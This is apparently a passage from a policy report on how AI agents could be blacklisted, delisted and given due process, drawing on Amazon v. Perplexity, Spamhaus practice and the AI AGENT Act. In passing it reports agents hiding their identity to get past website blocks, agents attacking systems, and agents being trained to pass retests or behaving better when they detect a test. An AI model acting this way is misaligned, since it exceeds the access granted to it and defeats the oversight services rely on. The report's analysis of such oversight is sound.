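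These blocks cover all agents, whether or not they have been shown to be reckless, so they are little help in deciding which agents belong on a blacklist. They are more useful for understanding enforcement. A bank only has to tell agents from people to enforce a ban on all agents, but it has to tell one agent from another to enforce a blacklist. A bank executive told Mills that the bank struggled to do this, and that it was also hard to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent or the agent had gained access by itself.

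Banning the whole class may make a blacklist harder to run later. A bank with such a ban refuses agents that identify themselves but may let in agents that pose as the customer. This gives providers a reason to hide even their well-behaved agents. Raj Ananthanpillai, head of the identity company Trua, told Smalley that blocking "just delays the inevitable" and argued for verified identity tokens. He has a product to sell, but services can't expect agents to identify themselves honestly if they refuse the ones that do.

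Most banks have authorised read-only access for agents or are moving towards it, according to Mills. Like existing budgeting apps, these agents could see balances but not move money. Banks are also planning how to secure accounts and restore customers' access quickly after a serious failure. A bank that relied on a blacklist would need such a plan too, because some listed agents would get through.

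### Amazon v. Perplexity

When technical blocks fail, a service may ask a court to enforce its refusal. The leading US case concerns Comet, Perplexity's web browser, which has an optional agent called the Assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the Amazon store. A browser or bot identifies itself to a website with a line of text called a user-agent string. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon's technical blocks and cease-and-desist letter did not keep the Assistant out.

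Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and its Californian counterpart. On 9 March 2026 federal district judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies during the case. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports that Chesney found the question close. The judge concluded that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity, even if Amazon's customers had.

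The order barred Perplexity from using agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's store and from creating accounts for that purpose. It also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained that way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. But the order never took effect, because Chesney put it on hold for a week and the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit then extended the pause pending the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

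On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Its decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers when the Assistant shops. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Comet runs on the user's own computer and loads Amazon's pages as any browser would. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next but never contact Amazon's servers.

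The judges reasoned as follows:

1. To access a computer, in the CFAA's sense, is to enter it.
2. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but did not itself enter Amazon's computers.
3. The Assistant could not be the one that entered them either, because the law applies to whoever gains access, meaning a person or a company, and the Assistant is a tool.
4. The user was therefore the one who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

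The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, so if Perplexity had broken it, customers who asked the Assistant to buy something might have been guilty of helping.

The answer had not seemed obvious at the June hearing, where Judge Eric Tung suggested that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers (Stockopedia). On that view, Perplexity would have been the visitor. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, said the outcome was legally and technically right (EFF).

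The court's reading fits the way Comet works, but under it the outcome depends heavily on where the software runs. If Perplexity had run the browser on its own servers, it would have contacted Amazon directly, though the shopper might not have noticed any difference. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns that agents which don't pass through the user's computer face a greater legal risk. The judges also left room for a different result where a company has more control over its agent. The ruling would therefore probably do little to help a company in OpenAI's position after the Hugging Face breach, since OpenAI ran the agents itself and no user had sent them there.

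Amazon also failed to convince the judges that it would suffer serious harm without the injunction. They found its argument that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product weak and abstract, and Amazon had offered little evidence of a security risk. Bristows' *Agentic AI* raises the question of whether the Hugging Face breach, which happened after the hearing, would have changed their view. The breach might have made the general danger more vivid, but it would not have shown that Comet was dangerous. A blacklist entry with solid evidence about a particular agent could be more useful to a court than news about a different company's agents.

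### What the ruling left open

The decision covers only the two hacking laws, on the evidence available early in the case. Amazon may still block the Assistant if it can recognise it. The court said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users, as quoted by Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, in comments added to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). The court also left open tort claims, which seek compensation for a wrongful injury. WSGR Data Advisor mentions two possible tort claims, trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property, here a server) and interference with a contract, and also federal rules against bypassing technical protections on copyrighted work.

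A contract claim against Perplexity would be difficult because Amazon's conditions on agents address users who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent". IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* argues that if anyone is breaking them, it is the customers. Amazon could close those customers' accounts, but that would punish people who wanted to shop there. In the same comments on McCarthy's post, Goldman says that if many websites write such conditions, people may break them without knowing it, but also asks why the law should not support a website owner who has clearly said no.

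On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to FindLaw. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* quotes Amazon as calling the agent "uniquely reckless". MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September and left the August ruling in place.

The case then returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Amazon now relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers did, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). If Amazon proved that Perplexity's servers did more than the judges believed, the August reasoning might no longer apply. No court appears to have ruled on the accusation yet.

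Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and Meta declined. Amazon then began blocking Muse on the evening before it filed the complaint. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details, but Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use passwords without seeing them. Amazon has a commercial interest in keeping out other companies' shopping agents, so its complaints need independent support before a list keeper relies on them.

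The case means that listing an agent would not by itself make its visits hacking. If the agent runs on the user's computer, a service that refuses it would have to rely mainly on technical defences and its agreement with the user. The agreement could bar customers from using agents that appear on a named list. The service would still have to tell customers which agents are listed, and most shoppers have never heard of the list. Showing an on-screen warning and then refusing the agent seems fairer than closing the customer's account.

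### Can a penalty deter software?

A refusal can protect a service even if it doesn't deter the agent. When a bank declines a transfer, the money stays where it is, whether or not the agent minds. A penalty deters only if somebody foresees it, wants to avoid it and can change what the agent does.

The legal scholar Noam Kolt doubts in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that the usual methods of controlling human agents will work on AI agents. An employer can reward good work, watch for misconduct and punish it. These methods depend on a worker who values money or reputation and can connect the penalty with the act. An AI agent may value neither, and it may act too fast for anyone to watch. Nobody may be able to reconstruct its reasons afterwards.

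Joel Leibo and co-authors are more optimistic in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025). They argue that society can give an AI agent some of a person's responsibilities without deciding whether it is conscious, so that there is an identifiable party to sanction. Other agents could then refuse to deal with a sanctioned agent. The boycott would work even if the agent felt nothing, because it could not do its job without trading partners.

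The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Kolt's doubt is strongest about deterrence, while a boycott can work just by blocking. But a boycott needs very wide participation, because an agent can try again at almost no cost. If a share *r* of other agents refuse it and it approaches *n* of them, the chance that at least one accepts is

1 − *rⁿ*,

assuming that they decide independently. If 80% refuse, an agent that makes ten attempts has an 89% chance of finding a partner. If 99% refuse, the chance falls to about 10%, but 100 attempts bring it back up to 63%. A listed agent that can search quickly will usually find someone who doesn't check the list.

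Some agents will also have a reason not to check the list. If a seller's agent earns a commission on each sale, it loses money whenever it refuses a buyer. The list keeper could threaten to list anyone who deals with a listed agent, as governments sometimes do with sanctions on countries. That would lead more agents to check, but it would also make each false listing more damaging, since the wrongly listed agent's honest partners could be listed too.

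An agent that plans ahead might respond to the threat of a listing if it knew about the list and needed access later. Its developers could also train it to avoid conduct that leads to a listing. Either way, the agent might learn to avoid getting caught rather than to avoid the conduct.

Penalties on people are easier to understand than penalties on agents. Suppose a provider earns $1 million a month from a shopping agent, and a listing would drive away 5% of that business. The provider would lose $50,000 a month, which is a good reason to pay someone to fix the agent. This can work even if the agent itself doesn't respond to the penalty. But it matters a great deal whether the penalty reaches someone who could have prevented the misconduct. A user who asked for running shoes has little control over how the agent gets past a block, while the provider decides whether the agent identifies itself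 and often what it does after a refusal.

The Ninth Circuit's answer, "the user," is reasonable for deciding who enters a computer under a hacking law, but it fits badly with deterrence. A list keeper needs to know whose decision would stop the conduct from happening again. For an agent designed to hide from websites, that decision is usually the provider's, even if the law treats each visit as the user's own.

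Sometimes the operator can't be penalised because it is anonymous, bankrupt or in a country that won't cooperate, or because it has abandoned an agent that is still running. It then makes more sense to sanction the agent itself. Maritime law similarly lets a court seize a ship to satisfy a claim even when its owner is out of reach. For an agent, the nearest equivalent would be for its cloud host to stop it and for payment firms to freeze its funds. But the agent may have copies running elsewhere, so the hosts would have to find them and stop them at about the same time.

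## How would an agent get off the list?

An accurate listing can end when it expires, when the list keeper grants a removal request, or when the operator proves that it has fixed the fault. A false listing should end with a correction. People who run email blacklists have used all these routes for years, and their experience suggests that one removal rule for all kinds of listing would work badly.

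### Why a correction should clear the record and a fix should not

Suppose a list keeper takes a shopping agent off its list and a shop later complains about the agent. On the figures used earlier, one complaint raises the chance that the agent is guilty from 10% to 36%. If the agent did steal last year, the list keeper might sensibly start at 40%, and the same complaint would raise that to 77%. The old theft is useful evidence even after the agent has been repaired. But if an impostor committed the theft, keeping it on the agent's record would make an innocent agent seem about twice as likely to be guilty.

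If a listing was false, the list keeper should remove the entry from everything that services can see, but keep a private record of the mistake so that false listings can be counted. If the listing was correct and the operator has since fixed the agent, the list keeper should mark the entry closed, and services should stop refusing the agent. Erasing the entry after a fix would let an operator repeatedly offend, repair the agent and return with a clean history.

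A closed entry can still do harm, since a cautious bank may refuse any agent that was ever listed. The list keeper could leave closed entries out of the file that services check automatically and show them only to people investigating a new complaint. It should probably also delete them after some years, because by then the agent may have little in common with what it was when it was listed.

### What the internet engineers recommend

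Lewis and Sergeant (2012), in *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices*, knew of more than 700 public email lists, the first of which appeared in 1997. Their document, also called RFC 6471, gives the consensus of a research group on spam. It is guidance and not a binding standard. Its main advice on removal is to:

- publish the criteria for listing and removal, follow them, and add no further obstacles once a listed party meets them
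- let listings expire unless the reason for them still exists
- answer removal requests within two days if possible, and within seven at most
- never charge for removal, a practice that Lewis and Sergeant put close to a "protection racket"
- make sure that the list itself doesn't block the emails asking for removal.

Lewis and Sergeant favour "no questions asked" removal for lists that detect abuse quickly. Anyone can request it, and the list keeper removes the address at once. If the spam continues, the detectors soon put the address back. This corrects most mistakes quickly and avoids many arguments.

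The same policy could work for an agent that posts spam, because a few more messages do little damage before the list keeper catches it again. It would be reckless for an agent that moves money, because one more theft could do far more harm than a few days of wrongful listing, and the victim might not notice for weeks.

Another problem with automatic expiry is that a listed agent may have no chance to reoffend. A shopping agent that every shop refuses can't steal, so the list keeper learns very little from its months without an offence. A blocked spammer, by contrast, usually keeps trying to send email, so the list keeper can see whether it has stopped. Expiry is still useful for minor offences and in case the list keeper loses interest. Lewis and Sergeant report that some operators shut down their email lists by listing the entire internet, sometimes without warning.

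### Spamhaus's different lists

Spamhaus, a non-profit organisation, publishes several blacklists that email providers use to filter messages. Each has its own way off.

| List | What leads to a listing | How the listing ends |
|---|---|---|
| Spamhaus Blocklist (SBL) | Researchers link an internet address to spam or other abuse | The company that runs the network requests removal and explains the fix |
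| Exploits Blocklist (XBL) | An address shows signs that someone has hijacked a machine | It expires some time after the bad behaviour stops |
| Domain Blocklist (DBL) | Mostly automated systems detect abuse involving a web domain | It usually expires when the activity stops, but earlier removal is possible |
| Policy Blocklist (PBL) | The address belongs to a range that should not send email directly | The administrator of a genuine mail server removes its address |
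| Register of Known Spamming Operations (ROKSO) | Several networks have disconnected a group for spamming | Spamhaus reviews the record after six months without spam |

The differences mostly follow from what each listing implies. An address on the PBL may have done nothing wrong, so Spamhaus says its administrator can remove it in about 15 minutes. Spamhaus' *Exploits Blocklist (XBL)* covers legitimate machines that strangers have taken over. It holds about 2 million listings and records about 650,000 detections a day. If every detection created a new listing, the average listing would last about three days. Spamhaus can keep listings this short because its systems will probably detect the machine again if it is still infected.

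The SBL is much smaller, with 30,000 to 40,000 listings, and people maintain it. Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions* explains that a listed customer can't request removal itself. It has to persuade its internet provider that the problem is over, and the provider then makes the request. If a network ignores its listings for long enough, Spamhaus may list the whole network.

The equivalent for agents would be to require the provider to support a removal request. The provider could check the repair, and it would lose credibility if it vouched for an agent that offended again. But an honest operator's agent would stay on the list if the provider were slow or wanted to drop the operator as a customer. It seems fairer to treat a provider's support as strong evidence without making it compulsory.

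ROKSO, Spamhaus's list of spam groups, is the strictest of the lists. Word to the Wise's *ROKSO* (2013), written by an email consultant, describes how Spamhaus treated a fix differently from a correction. Spamhaus accepted no ordinary removal requests. A group could ask for a review after six months without spam, and Spamhaus would retire its record if the spam had stopped. Spamhaus changed a record only if it became convinced that it had made a mistake. In every removal the consultant knew of, the group had either left the email business or radically changed how it worked.

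Honest senders do end up on Spamhaus's lists. In August 2025 the server for a network operators' discussion group appeared on one of them, apparently by mistake. A member who works for honest bulk senders told the NANOG mailing list (2025) that this rarely happened to his clients, and that Spamhaus normally fixed it quickly when it did. That is only one person's experience, but it suggests that a strict list also needs a fast way to correct errors.

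### e360 Insight v. Spamhaus

e360 Insight, an email marketing business in Illinois run by David Linhardt, spent five years in court over its place on ROKSO. The list was supposed to name only those that at least three internet providers had cut off, and e360 said that none had ever cut it off. It sued Spamhaus, then a British company, for defamation and for interfering with its existing and future business.

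Spamhaus first argued that the American court had no power over it, but gave up its defence in August 2006. Ripple (2007) recounts in *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project* that Spamhaus's lawyer told District Judge Charles Kocoras that "they want to do absolutely nothing". Kocoras warned that defeat was now a "dead-bang certainty".

On 13 September 2006 Kocoras entered a default judgment, which a court can give when the defendant doesn't contest the case. He awarded e360 $11,715,000, exactly the sum that Linhardt had claimed in a sworn statement. He also ordered Spamhaus to:

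- stop listing e360 or causing others to block its email, unless Spamhaus had clear and convincing evidence that e360 had broken US law
- stop urging e360's customers and suppliers to drop it, or telling them that it was a spammer
- post a notice for six months stating that the listing was a mistake and that e360 was not a spammer.

Spamhaus ignored the court order to delist e360, according to Techdirt's *Appeals Court Tosses Out $11 Million Ruling Against Spamhaus… For Now*. e360 asked Judge Kocoras to consider holding Spamhaus in contempt. He declined in October 2006 but left e360 free to ask again, according to the order in *e360 Insight vs. The Spamhaus Project* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2006).

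In August 2007 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the default, because Spamhaus had knowingly abandoned its defence. It threw out the damages, since Linhardt had offered little more than his own estimate, and it set aside the delisting order for several reasons:

1. Kocoras had not examined whether an order was necessary. e360 still had to show, for example, that money would not be an adequate remedy.
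2. The order went beyond what the default had established. The court had to accept e360's complaint as true, but that meant only that the listing was false when Spamhaus made it. If Spamhaus found new evidence of spamming, it could list e360 again.
3. The order rewrote Spamhaus's criteria. ROKSO was about breaking internet providers' terms, and Kocoras had replaced that with breaking US law.
4. The order made Spamhaus justify any future listing in advance, as if the listing were already unlawful.

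The judges also saw a free speech problem in banning future statements, but they did not need to resolve it. In *Spamhaus Appeal* (2007), a post on his blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, John Levine concluded that the most e360 could now hope for was an order barring Spamhaus from saying that e360 had been spamming in September 2006.

The case went back to Kocoras to decide the damages. Linhardt's claim rose to $135 million, then fell to $122 million and finally to $30 million. Kocoras (2010), in *e360 Insight, LLC et al v. Spamhaus Project, The*, found that e360 had made less than $332,000 in profit over its five years in business. He awarded $27,000 for a month's payments from three lost customers, and a dollar for each of the other two claims. He made no new order, because e360 had closed in January 2008.

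Both sides appealed. In *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project*, Hamilton (2011) explains that the $27,000 was revenue, while the law allowed e360 to recover only lost profit. e360 had not shown its costs, so the Seventh Circuit cut the award to three dollars, one for each claim.

None of these rulings settles whether e360 belonged on the list. Spamhaus lost on liability because it withdrew from the case, and e360's damages were cut to three dollars because it missed deadlines and offered figures that nobody believed. The 2007 opinion dates the listing from December 2003, while Kocoras dates it from 2006. Some evidence comes from outside the case. Spamhaus (2011) reports that another federal judge called e360 a "spammer" in a lawsuit that e360 lost to the internet provider Comcast, and Levine wrote that e360 had sent a lot of spam to his own users. Both were critics of e360, but their accounts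 bear more directly on whether it belonged on the list than the damages award does.

The appeal court's limit on the delisting order would also suit a blacklist of AI agents. If a list keeper wrongly blames an agent for a theft, the correction should permanently withdraw that accusation but still allow a new listing if the agent later steals from someone else. The case also shows the risk of relying on lawsuits for removal, since e360 had been out of business for more than three years when it won three dollars in damages.

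### Applying to Cloudflare's directory

An operator applies to put an agent on Cloudflare's allowlist by filling in a form on the company's dashboard, which then shows whether the application is waiting for review, accepted, rejected or cancelled. The dashboard doesn't show why an application was rejected, so the operator has to contact customer support to find out.

An unexplained rejection matters less than an unexplained blacklisting, because it doesn't publicly accuse anyone. But it can still waste an honest operator's time, because the operator can't tell what to fix. The problem might be a missing network address, which takes minutes to correct, or a suspicion that the agent has attacked websites.

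Cloudflare's published policy also doesn't describe how a bot removed from the allowlist can get back on. The operator can presumably apply again, but the policy lists no waiting period or required proof of repair. Cloudflare could reasonably add that a bot removed for unpatched security flaws can return once its operator has patched them.

Some secrecy about detection methods is justified. Spamhaus does not reveal exactly what triggers an XBL listing, because attackers would use the information to avoid detection. Lewis and Sergeant accept that a list keeper may hide the location of its spam traps, the unused email addresses that catch spammers. A list keeper for agents could tell an operator that its agent had ignored a spending limit, without identifying the test purchase used to detect this.

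### What would prove that an agent is fixed?

Spamhaus always wants to know how a problem was solved. For a spammer with a dedicated server, it suggests that the provider disconnect the server, clear the related address records and stop accepting the spammer's mail. Outsiders can check much of this. A fix to an AI agent is harder to check, because the fault may appear only occasionally and the operator may not know its cause.

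The most direct proof is for a new version to pass the test that the old one failed. One pass is rarely enough. If the fault still occurs in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing *n* clean runs in a row is

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

The table shows how many clean runs it takes to bring that chance down to 5% or less.

| How often the fault occurs | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 80% of runs | 2 |
| 10% of runs | 29 |
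| 1% of runs | 299 |
| 1 run in 23,500 | about 70,400 |

If an agent failed as often as Claude Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's rebuilt exercise (about 80% of runs), two clean runs would be good evidence that a new version had improved, but the new version might still fail in a third of runs. The list keeper should therefore decide what failure rate it can tolerate and test for that rate. The last row uses the rate at which Anthropic first found Claude attacking real systems, and few operators could afford the number of realistic runs needed to test for it. For rare faults, the list keeper would have to rely more on an explanation of the cause and on limits that contain the damage.

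### Training to the test

An operator who knows the test can train the agent to pass it without fixing the underlying fault. Suppose a shopping agent was listed for buying forty pairs of running shoes. Its operator could train it on hundreds of examples about shoes, and it might then pass a test about shoes but still order forty kettles.

Suppose half of the agents that come back for testing have been repaired, and that 95% of those pass. If the test cases are secret and only 10% of the unrepaired agents pass, about 90% of all passes come from repaired agents. If the cases leak and 90% of the unrepaired agents pass, that figure falls to 51%. A pass is then almost no evidence of repair, since half of the agents tested had been repaired anyway.

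The list keeper should publish what it tests for but write new cases for each test. It should also limit retakes, because an unrepaired agent with a 10% chance of passing each time has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, if the results are independent. Lewis and Sergeant suggest longer and longer lockouts for people who abuse removal requests, and the same penalty would work here. The operator should have to explain what it changed before each retake.

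Even with new test cases, an agent may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere. Records from real use are harder to fake, which is the main argument for a period of probation.

### Probation and a change of operator

During probation, services would let the agent back in with limits, which might include having a person confirm any payment over $50. The length of probation should depend on how much work the agent does. If an agent still misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks, it takes about 3,000 clean tasks to reduce the chance of missing the fault to 5%. An agent that does 100 tasks a day would finish in a month, while one that does five a day would need more than a year and a half. The $50 limit would keep the expected loss over those 3,000 tasks to about $150.

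An operator can behave well on probation and slip back afterwards. A Spamhaus volunteer, quoted in Word to the Wise's *Spamhaus*, described this pattern among companies that send bulk email for others. After a complaint, the spam from many of their customers dropped, then slowly returned to its previous level or higher. The volunteer mostly blamed managers who would not enforce rules against paying customers. But one company used a detailed report from Spamhaus to overhaul its business and became one of the best in the industry. Unannounced checks after probation would help to distinguish lasting reform from temporary improvement.

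A change of operator can also count as a repair if the old operator caused the problem. An honest buyer's agent should not stay listed forever because of a previous owner's fraud. But a sale does not fix a fault in the agent itself, and the buyer may be the old operator under another name. Spamhaus, for example, accused e360 of using a series of shell companies to hide that it was the source of its emails. The list keeper should therefore ask who now controls the agent's signing keys and bank account, and whether the old operator still receives any of the income.

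### When services keep an old copy of the list

Removal helps an agent only once the services that use the list receive the update. Spamhaus rebuilds the SBL every five minutes and has corrected large errors quickly. In December 2014, a coding error put every ".net" web address on part of its domain list for an hour. In November 2015, another fault caused many false listings, which Spamhaus removed the same day. That correction was due to spread within 15 minutes.

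Services that download the list and don't update their copy are a bigger problem. The expiry time on each copy helps only if the service's software enforces it. A shop may also have copied the entry into its own blacklist, which the list keeper's correction won't reach. Spamhaus could not have told everyone who had read e360's entry that it was disputed, because it published the list free of charge and, as Hamilton notes, did not collect readers' names.

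The keeper of an agent blacklist could require services to register before they download the list. When it removed an agent, it could send each service a signed notice stating whether the listing was a mistake or the operator had fixed the fault. Services would also have to delete mistaken entries from their own lists. The list keeper could give the operator a copy of the notice, which the agent could show to any service that still refused it. Registration would create a record of who uses the list, but the record need not show which agents visit which services, so the loss of privacy would be small.

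## What notice, hearing and appeal should a listed party have?

A list keeper should give the operator written reasons and a chance to answer before it lists an agent permanently. In an emergency it can act first, but it should then review the case quickly. US constitutional law leads to roughly this answer for governments, though no court appears to have applied it to a list of AI agents. The closest cases are two US government actions against Anthropic in 2026. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk in March, and the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw two models in June. Neither action put an agent on a list, but in both the government quickly blocked an AI company's products.

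### The rights belong to people and companies

The US Constitution forbids governments from depriving a "person" of life, liberty or property without due process. This includes companies but not software, so any right to a hearing belongs to the agent's operator, provider or user. Their interests can conflict. For example, an operator might blame a theft on the provider's latest update, while the provider blames the operator's instructions. A list keeper that heard only the provider could list the operator based on claims from the party that would benefit most from the listing.

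Notice also has to reach a human. In *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank* (1950), the US Supreme Court required notice "reasonably calculated" to inform the people affected. An email to an inbox that only the agent reads would hardly meet that standard. If the operator is anonymous, a registry of the kind Hadfield and colleagues propose could forward the notice without revealing the operator's identity.

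Due process applies to governments, not private list keepers. Spamhaus could list e360 without a hearing, and e360's only recourse was a lawsuit, which was still going when the company went out of business. Due process would probably apply if a government agency ran the list or ordered services to obey it.

Even a government list doesn't always trigger the right to a hearing. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a police chief post notices in liquor shops banning sales to a named woman for a year, without giving her a chance to object. Five years later, in *Paul v. Davis*, the Court considered a flyer of "active shoplifters" that Louisville police had sent to about 800 merchants. It included Edward Davis, who had been arrested but not convicted. The Court held that damage to his reputation alone did not deprive him of liberty or property.

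The shops had to refuse Constantineau, but the merchants could ignore the flyer about Davis. By the same logic, the operator of a listed agent would have a weaker claim if services were free to ignore the government's list. That distinction makes little sense when software checks the list automatically, because the operator loses the same business whether or not services are required to follow it.

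Legislatures sometimes impose procedures on private companies. Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a credit bureau must normally investigate a disputed entry within 30 days, and a business that turns someone down because of a report must tell them so. But the Act protects only individuals, so a company that operates a listed agent could not use it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that suspend an account to give reasons and to accept complaints for at least six months. Platforms can't leave decisions on those complaints entirely to software. A list keeper that hosts nobody's account or content would probably fall outside that law, but the same rules would suit a blacklist well.

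### Mathews v. Eldridge

When the US government does have to provide due process, courts usually decide how much by applying *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 officials concluded that he had recovered. They told him why, let him reply in writing and stopped the payments. He argued that they owed him an oral hearing first, and the Supreme Court disagreed. It weighed three factors:

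1. the private interest at stake
2. the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the extra safeguard.

Eldridge could have a full hearing later, with back pay if he won, and the Court thought medical reports suited a written procedure. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before officials ended welfare payments, because people on welfare may have nothing else to live on.

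The two sides in *Mathews* also disagreed about how often officials made mistakes. Reviewers had reversed 58.6% of the decisions that people appealed at one stage, but only 3.3% of all decisions. The Court concluded that statistics alone rarely settle whether a procedure is fair. The figures for Anthropic's account bans have a similar gap. A list keeper should publish both reversal rates, since either one is misleading without the other.

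The three factors can be put as a rough formula, though the Court did not do so. A hearing before a listing is worthwhile when

*r*·*L* > *A* + *D*,

where *r* is how much the hearing reduces the chance of listing an honest operator, *L* is what that operator would lose, *A* is the cost of the hearing, and *D* is the harm that a dishonest operator does while everyone waits for it.

Suppose that, for the payment agent from the earlier examples, the list keeper would be wrong 20% of the time without a hearing and 5% of the time with one. A hearing takes three days and costs $5,000.

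| | Urgent three-day suspension | Permanent listing after a suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Loss to an honest operator | $6,000 | $600,000 |
| Value of a prior hearing (15% of that loss) | $900 | $90,000 |
| Cost of the hearing | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected theft during the wait | $91,200 | None, because the agent is already suspended |
| Hold the hearing first? | No | Yes |

The suspension gives the list keeper time to hear the case, because it stops the theft in the meantime. But it can become a permanent listing if the list keeper neglects the case. At $2,000 a day, an honest operator would lose the full $600,000 in 300 days. Disability claimants in Eldridge's time waited more than a year for a final decision, and an operator who waited that long would be out of business. It would not recover its lost income unless the list keeper had agreed to compensate it. A suspension should therefore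 lapse on a fixed date unless the list keeper has reached a decision.

In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication in Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued that the Court cared too much about accuracy and neglected the dignity of the people affected. Someone accused of fraud may reasonably want to be heard even if the hearing won't change the result. This matters a great deal to a person who runs an agent at home and is accused of theft, and less to a large company whose shopping agent loses access to a website.

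The hearing can be less formal than a trial. A written exchange will often be enough, because signing keys, payment records and logs can settle most disputes about what an agent did. A conversation is more useful when the reviewer has to decide whether to believe someone, such as an operator who denies having ordered an agent to harass a critic. In either case, the reviewer should not be the person who made the listing.

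### What the AI AGENT Act would require

A bill in the US Senate contains some of these protections, although it would create an allowlist rather than a blacklist. Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports that Warner cited the Hugging Face breach when he presented the bill, and that the bill is now before the Senate Commerce Committee. The detailed procedure described here comes from the June draft, published by Warner's office as *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), and the wording may have changed before he introduced the bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the introduced bill also includes the main parts of the procedure.

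The draft would require online platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers to give access on fair terms to agents that users appoint to shop, post or manage settings for them. An agent's provider would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. If the FTC allowed it, the provider could register by vouching for itself, and the FTC or an approved certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. That is slow for a registry that *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, describes as "swift enough" to approve new services or quickly curtail bad ones. People who run agents for themselves would also have to register, because the draft counts them as providers.

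The FTC could deregister a provider if the provider or one of its agents broke the Act's duties, such as protecting users' data and acting with reasonable care. According to CyberScoop, the FTC could not forbid platforms to use a provider that fell short. The draft leaves the FTC to write the procedure for deregistration. It also leaves unclear how much misconduct would be enough. One clause allows deregistration when an agent "has violated" its duties, which could mean once, while another holds the provider responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations.

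Existing law would probably fill part of the gap. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make decisions, defines a licence broadly enough to include a registration. Before an agency starts proceedings to withdraw a licence, it must give written notice of the facts and a chance to comply, unless the violation was wilful or public health, interest or safety requires faster action. A careless provider would therefore probably get a warning and time to repair its agent, but a deliberate fraudster might not.

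The most detailed protections apply when a platform refuses an agent because it fails the platform's privacy or security standards. The platform must then:

- report the basis for the refusal to the FTC, which publishes the report without personal or sensitive business information
- tell the provider why the agent failed
- give the provider 14 days to meet the standards.

The 14-day period is in square brackets, which usually means the drafters have not settled its length. The platform can keep the agent out during that period until the provider shows that the agent meets the standards. The provider can also appeal to the FTC, which may restore access if it finds the refusal arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the information the platform submitted.

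That appeal applies only to denials "under this subparagraph", meaning those based on the privacy and security standards. The platform's other grounds for refusal are in a separate part of the draft, so the appeal doesn't cover them.

| Reason for refusing the agent | Reasons and time to fix | Appeal to the FTC |
|---|---|---|
| It fails the platform's privacy or security standards | Yes | Yes |
| It repeatedly facilitates fraud or malicious activity | Not required | None specified |
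| Its provider has not registered | Not required | None specified |
| The customer has withdrawn consent | Not required | None specified |

The last two rows are not very troubling, because a provider can check whether it is registered and a customer doesn't owe an agent an explanation. The gap for fraud matters much more, because fraud is the accusation closest to a blacklisting and the most damaging to a provider's reputation. A platform could also avoid having to explain itself or face an appeal by calling a series of security failures "malicious activity".

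Warner's drafters may have wanted to let platforms remove fraudsters at once. But extending the same protections to accusations of fraud would reduce safety only slightly, because the platform can already keep an agent out while the provider tries to meet the security standards. The platform could also withhold details that would help a real fraudster avoid detection.

The draft has a general complaints procedure, which might help a provider that believes a platform has wrongly accused its agent. Users, platforms and a "custodial user agent" can file complaints. The draft defines that last term as software, but the drafters presumably meant the provider. The draft sets no deadline for the FTC to rule on a complaint or an appeal, so a provider could win long after its customers had left.

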